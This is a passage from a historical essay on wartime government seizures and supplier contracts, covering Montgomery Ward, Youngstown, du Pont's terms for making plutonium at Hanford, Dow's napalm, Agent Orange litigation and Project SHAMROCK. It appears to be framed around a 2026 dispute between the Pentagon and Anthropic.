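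On October 30, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8928* (1941) authorized the Secretary of War to take any necessary steps, "including the use of troops", and let the president decide when the seizure should end. According to TIME, 2,100 soldiers arrived the next day with machine guns and fixed bayonets. Colonel Roy Jones took charge and ordered Hill and the company's vice president, Harold Crow, off the premises. A few days later, the Army also took over the company's seven branch plants.

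The Army avoided negotiating with the union because it wanted to seem impartial and thought that the people who would be bound by a contract should make it. Instead, the War Department made new management a condition of returning the company, and the directors reluctantly dismissed Hill and Crow. According to TIME, this was the first time since the defense program began that the government had removed a private company's managers because of a labor dispute. The department also advanced money on the company's contracts, which helped with its debts. Hill replied that such advances were normal, and that the company had fallen behind on its bills because the government was holding its customers' payments.

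The new president, Frederic Coburn, signed a contract on December 26 that recognized the union and settled wages. Baird adds that it required all workers to join the union. The Army left on December 29, by which time the air forces had decided that they could buy the parts elsewhere after all. Within three months the company was behind on production again, and it improved only after the old management regained control from the government's chosen managers in April 1942.

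Owners who cooperated fared better. The Navy had seized the Federal Shipbuilding yards at Kearny, New Jersey, in August 1941, also after the company rejected a labor recommendation. The company's officers stayed throughout and gave the Navy "damned good advice", according to a quote in TIME. The Navy returned the yards to the company in January 1942.

### Montgomery Ward and the removal of Sewell Avery

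Montgomery Ward was a retailer with 600 stores, 78,000 employees and a mail-order business second only to Sears's. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, disliked unions and the New Deal. In 1942, he said he would accept a union contract devised by the War Labor Board only if the president personally ordered it. Roosevelt did, and Avery gave in under protest. The next year, he refused to renew the contract, arguing that the union no longer represented a majority of the workers. The union struck in Chicago on April 12, 1944, and on April 25 Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over the company's Chicago operations.

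Montgomery Ward argued that a store was not a war plant. The 1943 act covered places equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining", and Ward's main business was selling clothes, car parts and farm supplies. But the company had promoted itself as essential to the war effort and had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce materials. Attorney General Francis Biddle replied that it could not claim to be essential only when that was profitable. He also argued that the president's constitutional powers would justify the seizure even without a statute.

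On April 27, Avery refused to leave his office, and Biddle had two soldiers carry him out, still in a sitting position with his arms crossed. Newspapers across the country ran a photograph of the scene on their front pages. Avery remained chairman and could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone.

In a Gallup poll, about 60 percent of Americans called the seizure a mistake. The House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate, but its inquiry did not lead to any law limiting such seizures, according to *A Brief History of Emergency Powers in the United States* (Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers, 1974). On May 9, the workers voted 2,340 to 1,565 to keep their union, and the government gave the company back the same day. A federal judge was still considering whether the seizure was legal, according to the American Heritage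 Center (2018).

Avery still would not accept maintenance of membership, and in December a strike broke out at his Detroit stores over a wage order. This time Roosevelt sent in the Army, which strongly objected. Stimson had already complained in the spring that soldiers should not be selling women's underwear. On December 28, the Army began taking over properties in nine cities. Managers refused to cooperate, so officers seized the company's records and dismissed store managers and senior supervisors.

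The Army also changed practices that had little to do with the original dispute. After asking the labor agencies for rulings, it let the union use bulletin boards and gave it information on individual wages, both of which Avery had refused. Unions and managers both tended to treat a seizure as a chance to win old arguments. A company that loses control of its premises by defending one condition may lose several others too.

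The government also went to court to have the seizure declared legal. The district judge ruled against it on both statutory and constitutional grounds, but left the Army in place while the government appealed. Officials feared harming their case, so they did little to impose maintenance of membership for the next few months. In June 1945, a divided appeals court reversed the decision. It held that "production" in the 1943 act included handling and transporting goods, so it did not need to rule on Biddle's constitutional argument. The Army then began carrying out the board's orders.

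The company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The war had ended by then, and the government returned the properties at one minute before midnight on October 18, 1945, the day before it filed its response with the Court. On November 5, the Court agreed to take the case, threw out the appeals court's ruling and had the suit dismissed as moot because there was no longer a live dispute. Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won on the statute.

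Most of the union's demands were in force by the time the Army left. Avery had held out for more than two years, and the courts never finally decided whether he had the right to. Politics helped him more than litigation did, because in an election year the photograph and the poll gave the government good reason to end the first seizure quickly.

### Wartime contracts and the power of Congress

Two other Supreme Court cases concerned companies that had done the work and wanted to keep the money. In one, *United States v. Bethlehem Steel*, the company had agreed in 1917 and 1918 to build ships for a federal corporation. The contracts repaid Bethlehem's costs, added a fee and gave it half of any savings below the estimated cost. The government later tried to get out of these terms, arguing that the estimates had been far too high, that Bethlehem had made a profit of about 22 percent, and that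 the government had signed only because it badly needed ships.

The Court ruled for Bethlehem in February 1942. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, found that the government had not acted under duress, because it could have taken over the shipyards if it disliked the terms. He thought the profits might well make people indignant, but that preventing them was Congress's job. Justice Frankfurter dissented, arguing that courts should not help one side profit from the other's desperate need. Black somewhat overstated the government's alternatives, given Baruch's doubts about running seized companies.

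The decision helped the contractor more than it helped contractors in general. Black wrote that since Congress could draft men to fight, its power to draft businesses to support them could be no less. Two months later, Congress responded to the problem of contractors' profits by authorizing the renegotiation of war contracts.

In *Lichter v. United States* (1948), several contractors challenged that law. They argued that the government had taken their property by recovering profits they had already earned, and that Congress had given officials too vague a standard, "excessive profits". The Court upheld the law, reasoning that Congress could have mobilized industry far more harshly and was free to choose this milder way of controlling the cost of a war. The contractors could not dispute the amounts because they had not first taken their cases to the Tax Court, as the law required.

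Under these rulings, a supplier could generally rely on its contract unless Congress decided otherwise. A written condition would have given a company some protection against officials who changed their minds, but little against a new statute.

### The steel mills in 1952

The best-known victory for companies over a wartime president came during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union wanted a raise, and a federal wage board had recommended one. The steel companies refused to agree unless the government allowed them a larger price increase than officials thought justified. On the evening of April 8, 1952, the day before a strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to stay and run them for the government.

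Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, Truman could have asked a court to stop the strike for up to 80 days while a committee prepared a report. He had chosen not to, partly because the union had already postponed its strike for about that long while the wage board considered the case. The DPA allowed him to requisition property, but the government's lawyers called this too cumbersome for the crisis. The 1943 act that Roosevelt had used against Montgomery Ward had expired. The lawyers instead relied on the president's constitutional powers and copied much of that argument almost word for word from the Montgomery Ward briefs.

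The companies sued at once. At the end of April, a district judge ordered the government to return the mills, but an appeals court suspended his order. The Supreme Court heard arguments on May 12 and 13 and ruled 6–3 against Truman on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Justice Black, writing for the Court, found that no statute authorized the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way of settling labor disputes, a point that Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* lists among the opinion's main arguments. Black did not think the president's role as commander in chief authorized the seizure either, because taking private property to keep production going was a job for lawmakers.

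The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately, and Justice Robert Jackson's opinion became the most influential part of the case. He did not think that presidential power had a fixed boundary. It varied with what Congress had done:

- When Congress has authorized an action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and that of Congress.
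- When Congress has been silent, the president can rely only on his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

Truman's seizure fell into the weakest category because Congress had already set procedures for handling emergency strikes and requisitioning property, and he had not followed them. Justice Tom Clark, who agreed only with the result, thought a president might have to act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had provided no means of dealing with it, but in this case Congress had provided some.

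Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, with Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He thought that a president facing a war and a nationwide steel stoppage could act to keep Congress's defense programs going until Congress decided what to do. He also pointed out that Jackson and Clark had taken broader views of presidential power as attorneys general. Vinson himself had advised Biddle on the Montgomery Ward seizures.

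Truman returned the mills immediately, and the workers walked out. The strike lasted more than 50 days, according to the National Constitution Center.

### Do courts protect companies that resist?

The steelmakers in *Youngstown* defied a president and won after only eight weeks, but their experience was unusual and doesn't prove that other companies with a good case could do the same. Bethlehem waited about 24 years for the ruling on its shipbuilding contracts, and Pewee Coal waited eight years for its $2,200. Montgomery Ward never got a final answer. The government could benefit from such delays by holding a plant through the emergency and returning it before the highest court had ruled.

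A lawsuit can still help a company before it is decided. In 1952, while the Supreme Court considered the steel case, it barred Sawyer from changing the steelworkers' terms without both sides' consent, which protected the companies from the raise they were resisting. Avery gained several months in a similar way, although he had lost control of his stores. For a supplier trying to outlast a short emergency, a few months may be worth as much as winning the case years later.

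*Youngstown* also limits the president much more than Congress. The steelmakers won because no statute authorized Truman's seizure of the mills, and six justices would probably have seen the case very differently if Congress had passed one. When the executive relies on a statute, as the Pentagon did against Anthropic in 2026, the dispute is more likely to be about what the statute covers and whether officials followed it. The appeals court's reading of "production" in the Montgomery Ward case suggests that wartime judges may read such terms broadly.

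None of these courts decided that a company was entitled to keep the term it was fighting for. Judges returned property or awarded money, and the steelmakers still had to bargain with the union. A supplier defending a safety condition could win a case like *Youngstown*, recover its plant, and then face the same demand from a president who had first obtained authorization from Congress.

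## What conditions did du Pont get for making plutonium?

In the fall of 1942, the U.S. Army asked du Pont to build and run factories for plutonium, an artificial element that physicists thought could fuel an atomic bomb. Nobody had yet made more than a speck of it. Du Pont had been in much the same position in 1917, when the Army needed the Old Hickory powder plant and could not easily get it from anyone else. The company held out for money then, but in 1942 it asked for almost none and wanted protection instead.

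### Why du Pont hesitated

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build an atomic bomb, in September 1942. Physicists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory planned to make plutonium by exposing uranium to neutrons in a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, and to separate out the new element chemically. Stone and Webster, the engineering firm responsible for the plutonium plants, already had too much work. Groves decided that only du Pont could design, build and run them.

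Some of the scientists told Groves that with 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen they could design and build the plant themselves, according to his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025). Groves thought this absurd, and he was probably right, since the construction force eventually reached 45,000. In the bargaining model, this means that R, the cost of replacing the supplier, was very high.

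Compelling du Pont looked no more promising. Compulsory orders covered only what a company was able to make, and it was far from clear that anyone could make plutonium by the pound. The Army could seize a shell factory and keep the machines running, but for plutonium it needed du Pont's engineers to design something new, which is hard to order people to do well.

Du Pont got involved in stages. In August it lent chemical engineers to the Chicago laboratory without knowing what they would work on. In October it agreed to help design a pilot plant for separating plutonium, still without knowing the purpose, which it learned in November. Its staff spent three days in Chicago and reported grave difficulties but no obviously fatal ones. The company then suggested that the government compare plutonium with two rival routes to a bomb, and three of its employees joined the committee that made the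 comparison. The government asked again in December, and du Pont signed a preliminary contract on the 21st.

This chronology comes from a September 1943 document that the government, the university and du Pont all agreed to, reproduced as the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. It records du Pont's "extreme reluctance", which the company had an interest in recording because the document also explains why the government should pay for any accident. But Groves, who had no such interest, also described the company as having serious doubts.

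Du Pont was a chemical company with no experience of nuclear physics, and it knew of no other industrial company that had any. Its managers told Groves that nylon, which was simple by comparison, had taken them years to get into mass production. In a 1965 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*), Carpenter, du Pont's wartime president, compared the job to building a perpetual motion machine, but he was more worried about an accident. He said the conceivable losses were "cataclysmic" and, without protection, could have wiped out the company.

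Groves replied that Germany might be working on the same weapon, that the only defense was the fear of retaliation, and that success would shorten the war. Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, that du Pont accepted only because the War Department considered the work vital and because Groves said that Roosevelt personally agreed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) adds that it took a telephone call from Roosevelt to persuade Carpenter, the company's president. That seems doubtful, because Carpenter recalled that Groves and his deputy were practically the only people who dealt with du Pont at that stage.

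According to Groves, du Pont's directors then approved the project without turning over the papers in front of them that explained it. Carpenter thought this account was a little dramatic and couldn't confirm it, but he agreed that the board of about thirty had approved the executive committee's recommendation without going into detail. So perhaps nine people at the top of the company had weighed the risk.

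### Less money and more protection

The government repaid all of du Pont's costs and added a fixed fee of $1. Du Pont agreed to return any unspent part of its overhead allowance. The plant, at Hanford in Washington State, cost about $350 million, according to Time's *how to make a buck*. Carpenter had wanted no fee, but the contract included the dollar for legal reasons. Groves recalled that the government paid it soon after Japan's surrender, and that auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term.

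At Hanford, du Pont gave up the profit from both construction and operation, whereas at Old Hickory it had given up only the profit from construction. Carpenter admitted that this was "not entirely unselfish". The company remembered the accusations of profiteering after the First World War, which the Nye Committee had revived, and he expected worse if du Pont profited heavily from a project that failed.

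Du Pont also gave up little money by forgoing a profit. A 6 percent fee on $350 million would have been $21 million. If the 90 percent excess profits tax had applied to all of that, the company would have kept about $2.1 million, a small reward for taking a risk that might destroy it. Officials could still have reopened the contract under the 1942 renegotiation law.

Du Pont also insisted on having no patent rights from Hanford and no duty even to report inventions, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that ran the project. The company accepted the usual patent terms in its other contracts with the project. The government had little reason to object, since Roosevelt had ordered in the summer of 1942 that patents be used to control the project as far as possible.

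Du Pont wanted protection in return, and only the government could provide it. In a passage excerpted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), Groves explained why no insurer could. Insurers share large risks among many companies, which would have meant telling all of them about a secret weapon. Even with full disclosure, they could not have set a price, because nobody knew what kinds of harm to expect, how likely they were, how long they would last or how far they might spread. Groves was thinking of the workers who had applied luminous paint to watch dials during the First World War and had fallen ill only years later.

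The government accepted responsibility for the results of the work, including harm caused by the acts or omissions of du Pont's own employees. It set up a fund for smaller claims and put it under the company's control, so that money would still be there if illnesses appeared decades later, though the government had to approve each payment. Du Pont also asked for a letter to Roosevelt explaining the arrangement. He initialed it, and the company kept a copy. A contract signed by an Army officer might have seemed weak backing for an unlimited promise, and the initialed letter gave du Pont evidence that the president knew about it.

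The low fee and the broad indemnity were linked. Carpenter said that joining the government as an unpaid partner had also given du Pont the full protection it needed. If the company had collected $21 million, it would have found it harder to argue that taxpayers should carry all the risk.

Other terms protected the company and its staff. Du Pont could pay its people at Hanford on its own salary scales, which were at least one and a half times what the government paid for similar work. It could also leave nine months after the war ended. It promised only to try, since nobody could guarantee that the plant would work.

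These terms settled who would pay for an accident but did not make one less likely. An indemnity can even make a company careless, because it no longer pays for its mistakes. Du Pont had other reasons to be careful, including the thousands of its own people on the site and its reputation for safety. That reputation dated from its founder, who built his house a few hundred yards from his powder mill, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. But the plant's safety depended on its location and design.

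### Who controlled safety at Hanford?

Du Pont recommended the equipment, but the University of Chicago had to agree and the government had to accept the result. The company depended on the university for its physics but had a say in the designs it built. It understood the main aims to be speed and certainty of production "coupled with safety in operation", with cost secondary. That made it easier to win safety measures that cost money than ones that delayed production.

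The government went to great lengths to isolate the plant. The original plan was to make plutonium in Tennessee, but Groves concluded at the end of 1942 that the area was not isolated enough. Two du Pont engineers and an Army officer toured possible sites in the West over Christmas and preferred Hanford. After consulting du Pont and the Chicago scientists, Groves had required that no main railroad or highway be within ten miles of a reactor or separation plant, and no town of more than 1,000 people within twenty. The government bought about 195 square miles for the operating area and leased about 400 more around it to keep people out. The reactors stood six to seven miles apart, so that an accident at one would be less likely to disable the others.

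Groves also wanted this isolation, so du Pont did not have to fight for it. The isolation was also a compromise, because the plant needed a large river, a great deal of electricity and a railroad nearby. The precautions protected people who had no say in them, because secrecy prevented the government from asking local residents or even the state's representatives in Congress for their consent.

Du Pont had more influence over the cooling system. The Chicago laboratory first chose helium gas to remove the enormous heat of a large reactor. Du Pont accepted this at first but decided on water after further study. Smyth gives several reasons for the change. High-pressure helium could leak and carry radioactive impurities with it, large blowers were hard to get quickly, and a helium-cooled reactor would be awkward to load and would produce less power for the same amount of uranium. The physicist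 Eugene Wigner and his group at Chicago had long favored water, so du Pont was choosing between two of the scientists' proposals rather than overruling them all.

Water brought a danger of its own. It flowed through narrow gaps around the uranium, where it absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going. If the flow stopped, the sequence could run as follows:

1. After about three seconds, the water in the hottest tubes begins to boil.
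2. Steam pushes the remaining water out, so less water is left to absorb neutrons.
3. The reaction speeds up and produces more heat, which drives water from more tubes.
4. The aluminum around the uranium melts, the uranium burns on contact with air, and radioactive smoke spreads beyond the plant.

Tests suggested that rising temperature would slow the reaction before the uranium melted, but the uranium could still burn once its aluminum covering was gone. The plans therefore called for two sets of pumps with independent power supplies, reserve water tanks, and rods that would drop in within 1.5 seconds to stop the reaction. The parties to the 1943 memorandum acknowledged that "No precautions will guarantee safety". The B Reactor Museum Association compares their description of an accident to what happened at Chernobyl 43 years later.

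The best-known example of du Pont's caution is the number of tubes built to hold the uranium. The 1943 memorandum gives about 1,500 for each reactor, but the first one, B Reactor, had 2,004 when it was finished because du Pont's engineers wanted a margin in case the physicists' calculations were wrong. When B Reactor started up in September 1944, it lost power within hours and shut itself down. A form of xenon produced by the reaction was absorbing too many neutrons for the reaction to continue. The reactor started again when most of the xenon had decayed, then shut down again. Loading uranium into the spare tubes made the reaction strong enough to overcome the effect.

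The danger had been partly foreseen, since the 1943 memorandum warned that by-products might "poison" the reactor. The spare tubes protected output more than people, but they show how valuable control over design was to both sides. Without them, the government might have had to modify or rebuild reactors that were almost impossible to repair inside because of radiation.

Distance and shielding were the workers' main protection. About five feet of iron, steel and pressed wood surrounded each reactor, and operators handled the used uranium by remote control. The company planned regular medical examinations and housed the permanent staff more than twenty miles from the nearest reactor. Carpenter remembered a plan to evacuate about 50,000 people by car, and arrangements with towns as far as 100 miles away. His memory of these arrangements is hard to reconcile with the secrecy, unless officials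 gave the towns another reason for them.

Secrecy also kept most workers from judging the risk for themselves. Construction workers did not know what they were building, and du Pont's engineers learned what to do but not always why. The parties to the memorandum admitted that this had harmed the quality of the work as well as its speed. Smaller companies that handled radioactive material for du Pont or the university were sometimes worse off. Du Pont and the university were indemnified, but a later Department of Energy review covered sites whose operators knew little or nothing about the materials or their hazards.

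### Building before the pilot plant had run

The condition that would have mattered most to du Pont's engineers was time to learn from a smaller plant, and the company did not get it. With a new chemical process, du Pont normally went from the laboratory to a small trial plant, then a pilot plant, and then a first full-size unit. It told the government that it would expect plutonium to need more of these steps, and longer ones, but the government answered that the war could not wait.

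| Reactor | Power (kilowatts) | Cooling | Construction began |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Chicago reactor | 0.2 | None | November 1942 |
| Pilot reactor, Tennessee | 1,000 | Air | February 1943 |
| B Reactor, Hanford | 250,000 | Water | October 1943 |

B Reactor at Hanford had 250 times the planned power of the pilot reactor and more than a million times the power of the first reactor. Its construction began before the pilot was complete. The pilot also used a different cooling system, so du Pont would have learned little from even a long trial about corrosion or blockages in Hanford's water channels. Smyth thought no engineer in his right mind would attempt such a leap in peacetime.

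The pilot plant was more useful for the chemistry. It supplied small amounts of plutonium and helped solve problems in separating it, though the design of the Hanford separation plants was already far along when the results arrived. Du Pont won one concession at the pilot plant. It built the plant but did not want to run it, partly because of the liability, so the university ran it while du Pont's staff trained alongside.

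The project put off dealing with some dangers. The separation process would leave 25 million gallons of radioactive liquid for each year of full operation, and nobody had time to develop a way of treating it, so the plan was to store it indefinitely. Du Pont could accept this partly because the waste, like everything else at Hanford, belonged to the government.

Carpenter recalled that when the plant was running badly, Secretary of War Stimson told him in effect that the war depended on du Pont. The plant produced the plutonium in time and without a major accident. That doesn't prove the schedule was safe, since a risky schedule can succeed, and du Pont's own engineers had described in detail how this one might fail.

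### Leaving Hanford and coming back

During the negotiations, du Pont had vowed to stay out of the bomb business after the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It used its right to leave, and General Electric took over Hanford in September 1946. The change was fairly easy for the government, which owned the site, the reactors and the plutonium and had to replace only the company running them. Losing du Pont in 1942 would have stopped the plutonium program, but by 1946 R had fallen so far that the government could let the company go.

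General Electric, which Carpenter remembered as "very anxious" to take over, wanted a future in atomic energy, while du Pont did not. As part of the arrangement, the government financed the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory near General Electric's main works in Schenectady, New York. The difference between the companies had already appeared in wartime patent talks. In three earlier contracts, General Electric had insisted on owning inventions that were not important to the bomb project, subject to a government license. It later accepted the standard patent terms in most such work. A company that expects to build a business in a new field can gain more than its fee from a government contract, so it has more to lose by walking away.

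Du Pont stayed out for less than four years. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had replaced the Manhattan Project, wanted new reactors to make material for the hydrogen bomb. It turned to du Pont, which signed up for another $1 fee on the same terms as at Hanford. Officials seem to have moved quickly. According to commission minutes published by ICAAD, a human rights group, they approved a press release about du Pont's role while they were still working out the preliminary contract and before a House committee had acted on the budget request.

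Carpenter thought that the new plant, Savannah River in South Carolina, cost three or four times as much as Hanford. "So, we didn't gain very much by that operation," he said of leaving. Du Pont's atomic work continued until 1989, according to an archive guide from the American Institute of Physics. An exit clause lets a company end a contract, but it doesn't stop the state from asking again. Du Pont used its right to leave and was still the obvious choice when the next emergency came, because it had shown that it could do the job.

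AT&T accepted a similar arrangement in 1949, when President Truman asked it to take over Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the nonnuclear parts of atomic weapons. It ran the laboratory for no fee and no profit until 1993. AT&T also had a reputation to protect, since the Justice Department had sued it earlier in 1949 to break up its telephone equipment business. Forgoing profit gave critics no weapons earnings to attack, though it would not have settled the lawsuit. Both du Pont and AT&T were large companies with enough other business to afford to treat weapons work as a public service, which a smaller company that depended on the contract could not have done.

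### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Hanford's arrangement of public ownership and private operation became law for the whole field just as du Pont was leaving. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country, meaning material such as plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It also gave the Commission ownership of every plant that produced such material, except small research reactors. The act barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and tightly restricted the release of information.

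Companies could still run these plants under contract, as General Electric did. They could negotiate fees, liability, staffing and when they might leave. But no company could build its own plutonium plant, sell to another customer or withhold a patent to force a change in policy. Congress had used public ownership, the harshest instrument in the first section, but still depended on private companies for much of the skill.

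The state took full control without having to seize du Pont's property, because du Pont had never owned Hanford and had refused the patents. The terms that protected du Pont from loss and from charges of profiteering also made it easy for the state to take over. In 1954, Congress relaxed the rules to let private companies own power reactors, but the weapons program stayed under government control.

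### What du Pont never asked for

Du Pont's financial conditions lasted best. They were in writing, the government honored them, and du Pont obtained them again in 1950. The indemnity still mattered half a century later. People who had lived near Hanford sued du Pont and other operators over wartime and postwar releases of radiation, and the government covered the companies' costs. On technical safety, du Pont got isolation, shielding and a large say in the design, but the government refused to slow down for a proper trial. It accepted precautions that required money or land more readily than ones that would have delayed the work by months.

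Du Pont made no attempt to limit how the government used the plutonium. It declared that it had "no knowledge" of whether the material would work as a weapon and expressed no opinion on it. Its responsibility ended when it delivered the plutonium to the government at the plant. Some of the Chicago scientists tried in 1945 to influence how the government would use the bomb, but du Pont preferred not to get involved. We therefore can't tell from its experience whether a company that was so hard to replace could have won an end-use restriction.

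Carpenter knew about the test explosion in New Mexico in July 1945, but not about the plan to bomb Hiroshima. On August 6, Groves telephoned him during a General Motors committee meeting to thank du Pont for its work. Carpenter hadn't seen the news and wondered whether the general had been drinking. The Hiroshima bomb contained uranium from Tennessee, but the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki three days later contained plutonium from Hanford.

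## Have suppliers been able to limit how the state used their products?

Most wartime suppliers, like du Pont at Hanford, set no limits on how the government used their products, so Ford's refusal to build engines for Britain was unusual. After 1945, a few American companies objected to what the government wanted from them or asked for limits on it. The best-known disputes concern chemicals for the Vietnam War and access to private communications.

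In such disputes, a company may keep itself out of work it objects to, it may change what the state does, or the state may get the same thing from another supplier. These results are easy to confuse. A company that has stayed out can easily believe it has stopped the work when the state has only switched suppliers.

### Dow and napalm

Napalm is a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it burns. In 1965, the Air Force wanted a new version containing the plastic polystyrene and asked Dow Chemical to bid because it was a leading producer. Within two years, protesters were picketing Dow's plants, boycotting its products and blocking its recruiters on college campuses. H. D. Doan, the company's president, answered them in a Dow magazine in 1967.

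Dow could have given up napalm at little cost, since the contract had brought in about $5 million the year before, less than half of 1 percent of the company's sales. As the only company still making napalm, Dow might also have had some influence over how the Air Force used it. But Doan didn't describe asking for any limit on its use. The board had reconsidered the contract and kept it because it thought a company should make what soldiers need in wartime if it can.

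Critics compared Dow to the German industrialists who pleaded at Nuremberg that they were only following orders. Doan replied that the American government, unlike Hitler's, still answered to the people. He said Dow would stop supporting it only if despotic leaders turned the country away from its historic purposes. This was a kind of exit condition, but an ordinary dispute about a weapon could not have triggered it. Doan answered the charge that pilots were dropping napalm indiscriminately by quoting a letter from Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, whose denial Dow had little means of checking.

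TIME's *Dow Drops Napalm* reports that Dow's napalm contract ran out in May 1969 and that few people noticed. Students at Notre Dame later locked up a Dow recruiter over napalm, even though the company no longer made it. Beachcomber's *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, a local newspaper article, says that Dow gave up the contract because of the bad publicity and that a subsidiary of American Electric took it over. Science for the People's *Who Are the Mad Bombers?* lists a contract that American Electric won on July 11, 1969, for 4.5 million pounds of napalm loaded into bomb cases, and another in October, worth $9.2 million, for filled firebombs.

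The Air Force therefore had a new supplier about two months after Dow's contract ended. According to EBSCO, other manufacturers had already stopped making this type of napalm because of protests and publicity. Each time, another company was willing to make it.

### Agent Orange and the limits of an unwritten condition

Agent Orange was a herbicide that the military sprayed over Vietnam to clear forests that hid enemy troops and to destroy their food. It could contain dioxin, an extremely toxic by-product, depending on how a company made it. The government bought Agent Orange under DPA contracts from 1964 to 1968. The military dictated the formula and required the drums to carry an orange band and nothing that identified the contents.

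Hercules wanted all of the herbicide business, according to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996). Another manufacturer, Wm. T. Thompson, declined to bid. The Defense Department wanted Thompson's output as well, so it used the DPA to require the company to supply the herbicide under two contracts, in 1967 and 1968. Thompson's reasons are unclear, but it probably wasn't taking a stand on safety, since the Federal Circuit's *Hercules Incorporated v. the United States* (1994) notes that there was no evidence it knew of the health risks. Still, the case shows that the government was willing to compel a reluctant supplier during a limited war.

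Hercules did change its process after learning of the risks in 1965, and from 1966 its product contained no measurable dioxin. But the military mixed the herbicide from all its suppliers in large drums, so a soldier handling one of those drums got little benefit from Hercules's precaution.

From 1979, veterans and their families sued the manufacturers over cancers, miscarriages and birth defects. In May 1984, hours before trial, the companies agreed to pay $180 million. Hercules's share was about $18.8 million and Thompson's about $3.1 million, and the two had also spent more than $9 million on their defense. They sued the government to get this money back.

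One of Hercules's arguments was that the government, by buying the herbicide, had implicitly promised to use it with proper precautions and warnings. Hercules called this a "reverse warranty", and it would have been an unwritten condition on end use. The trial court found no sign that the two sides had agreed to such a condition, and the Federal Circuit upheld its decision.

Two other arguments reached the Supreme Court. In the Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the justices ruled 6–2 against both companies:

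- **The specifications.** A government that tells a contractor how to make something does promise that the instructions will work. The Court held that this promise covers making the product and doesn't extend to lawsuits by people whom the product later harms.
- **Indemnity.** Thompson argued that a government that had forced it to make the herbicide, and knew more about the dangers, must have meant to cover its losses. The Court replied that federal officials generally can't promise money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress had also set up procedures for granting indemnities openly, so courts should be slow to infer a hidden one.

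The DPA provides that nobody shall be liable for damages resulting from compliance with an order under it. The Court read this as a possible defense against lawsuits, not as a promise to repay a company that has settled one. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented, finding the record too thin to rule out such a promise.

The companies might have paid the veterans nothing if they had gone to trial. Courts were coming to accept that a contractor isn't liable if the government set the specifications, the product met them, and the government knew at least as much about the hazards as the contractor did. The manufacturers used this defense successfully against nearly 300 veterans who had stayed out of the settlement. But the defense protects suppliers for following the government's specifications closely, so it gives them little reason to dispute those specifications.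 Du Pont, which had its indemnity in writing before starting work at Hanford, was in a much safer position than Thompson, which had been forced to take on its work.

### The telegraph companies and Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the military access to all international telegrams. The Army wanted to keep reading foreign ones in peacetime, and in August 1945 it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for copies. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, reconstructed what happened next.

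ITT "very definitely and finally refused". The Army's representatives then went to Western Union, which agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled the program illegal. On August 21, they returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only holdout. ITT's president agreed the same day, on the condition that the Attorney General found the program legal, and RCA's president also wanted to hear from the Attorney General first. The companies' own lawyers had advised them not to take part. Disclosing the contents of a telegram was an offense, and executives worried that the telegraph workers' union would report them.

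The committee found no evidence that the Attorney General gave the assurance in 1945, but all three companies had joined by early October. They asked again in 1947, this time for the president's assurance as well. In December, James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, told ITT and RCA that he was speaking for President Truman and that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he couldn't bind his successors. In 1948, his office asked Congress to change the law, but the bill never reached the Senate floor. His successor renewed the assurances in 1949, and the companies seem never to have asked again.

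These assurances protected the companies from the law but did nothing for their customers. RCA came closer to restricting end use. It had agreed in 1945 that the Army would film "only the desired traffic", and a former executive recalled an understanding that the Army would pick out only certain foreign messages. He said nobody ever put this in writing.

The understanding may have held for nearly two decades, because sorting paper tapes by hand was slow. In 1963, RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape. By 1964, the National Security Agency (NSA), which had inherited the program, could search them electronically, including for the names of Americans on its watch lists. In SHAMROCK's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. No company official could recall asking what the agency did with the telegrams.

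In *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Snider (1999) recalls telling Louis Tordella, the agency's former deputy director, that companies that handed over their tapes had to bear some responsibility for how the government used them. Snider was then a young lawyer on the committee's staff. Tordella lost his temper and said that the companies had acted out of patriotism, had taken no money, and had assumed that the NSA wanted only foreign intelligence. This is probably true, but a supplier can't know whether a condition is still being met if it never checks.

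Of the three companies, only Western Union International seems to have ended its part in SHAMROCK. An executive found the NSA's microfilm machine in the company's transmission room in the 1960s and questioned it, but the copying continued until officials discovered it again in 1972 and stopped it. By then, the company was copying only messages to one foreign country. The other two companies continued until May 1975, when the Secretary of Defense ended the program. According to the NSA, it was no longer producing much of value and was more likely to be exposed.

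### Qwest and the phone records

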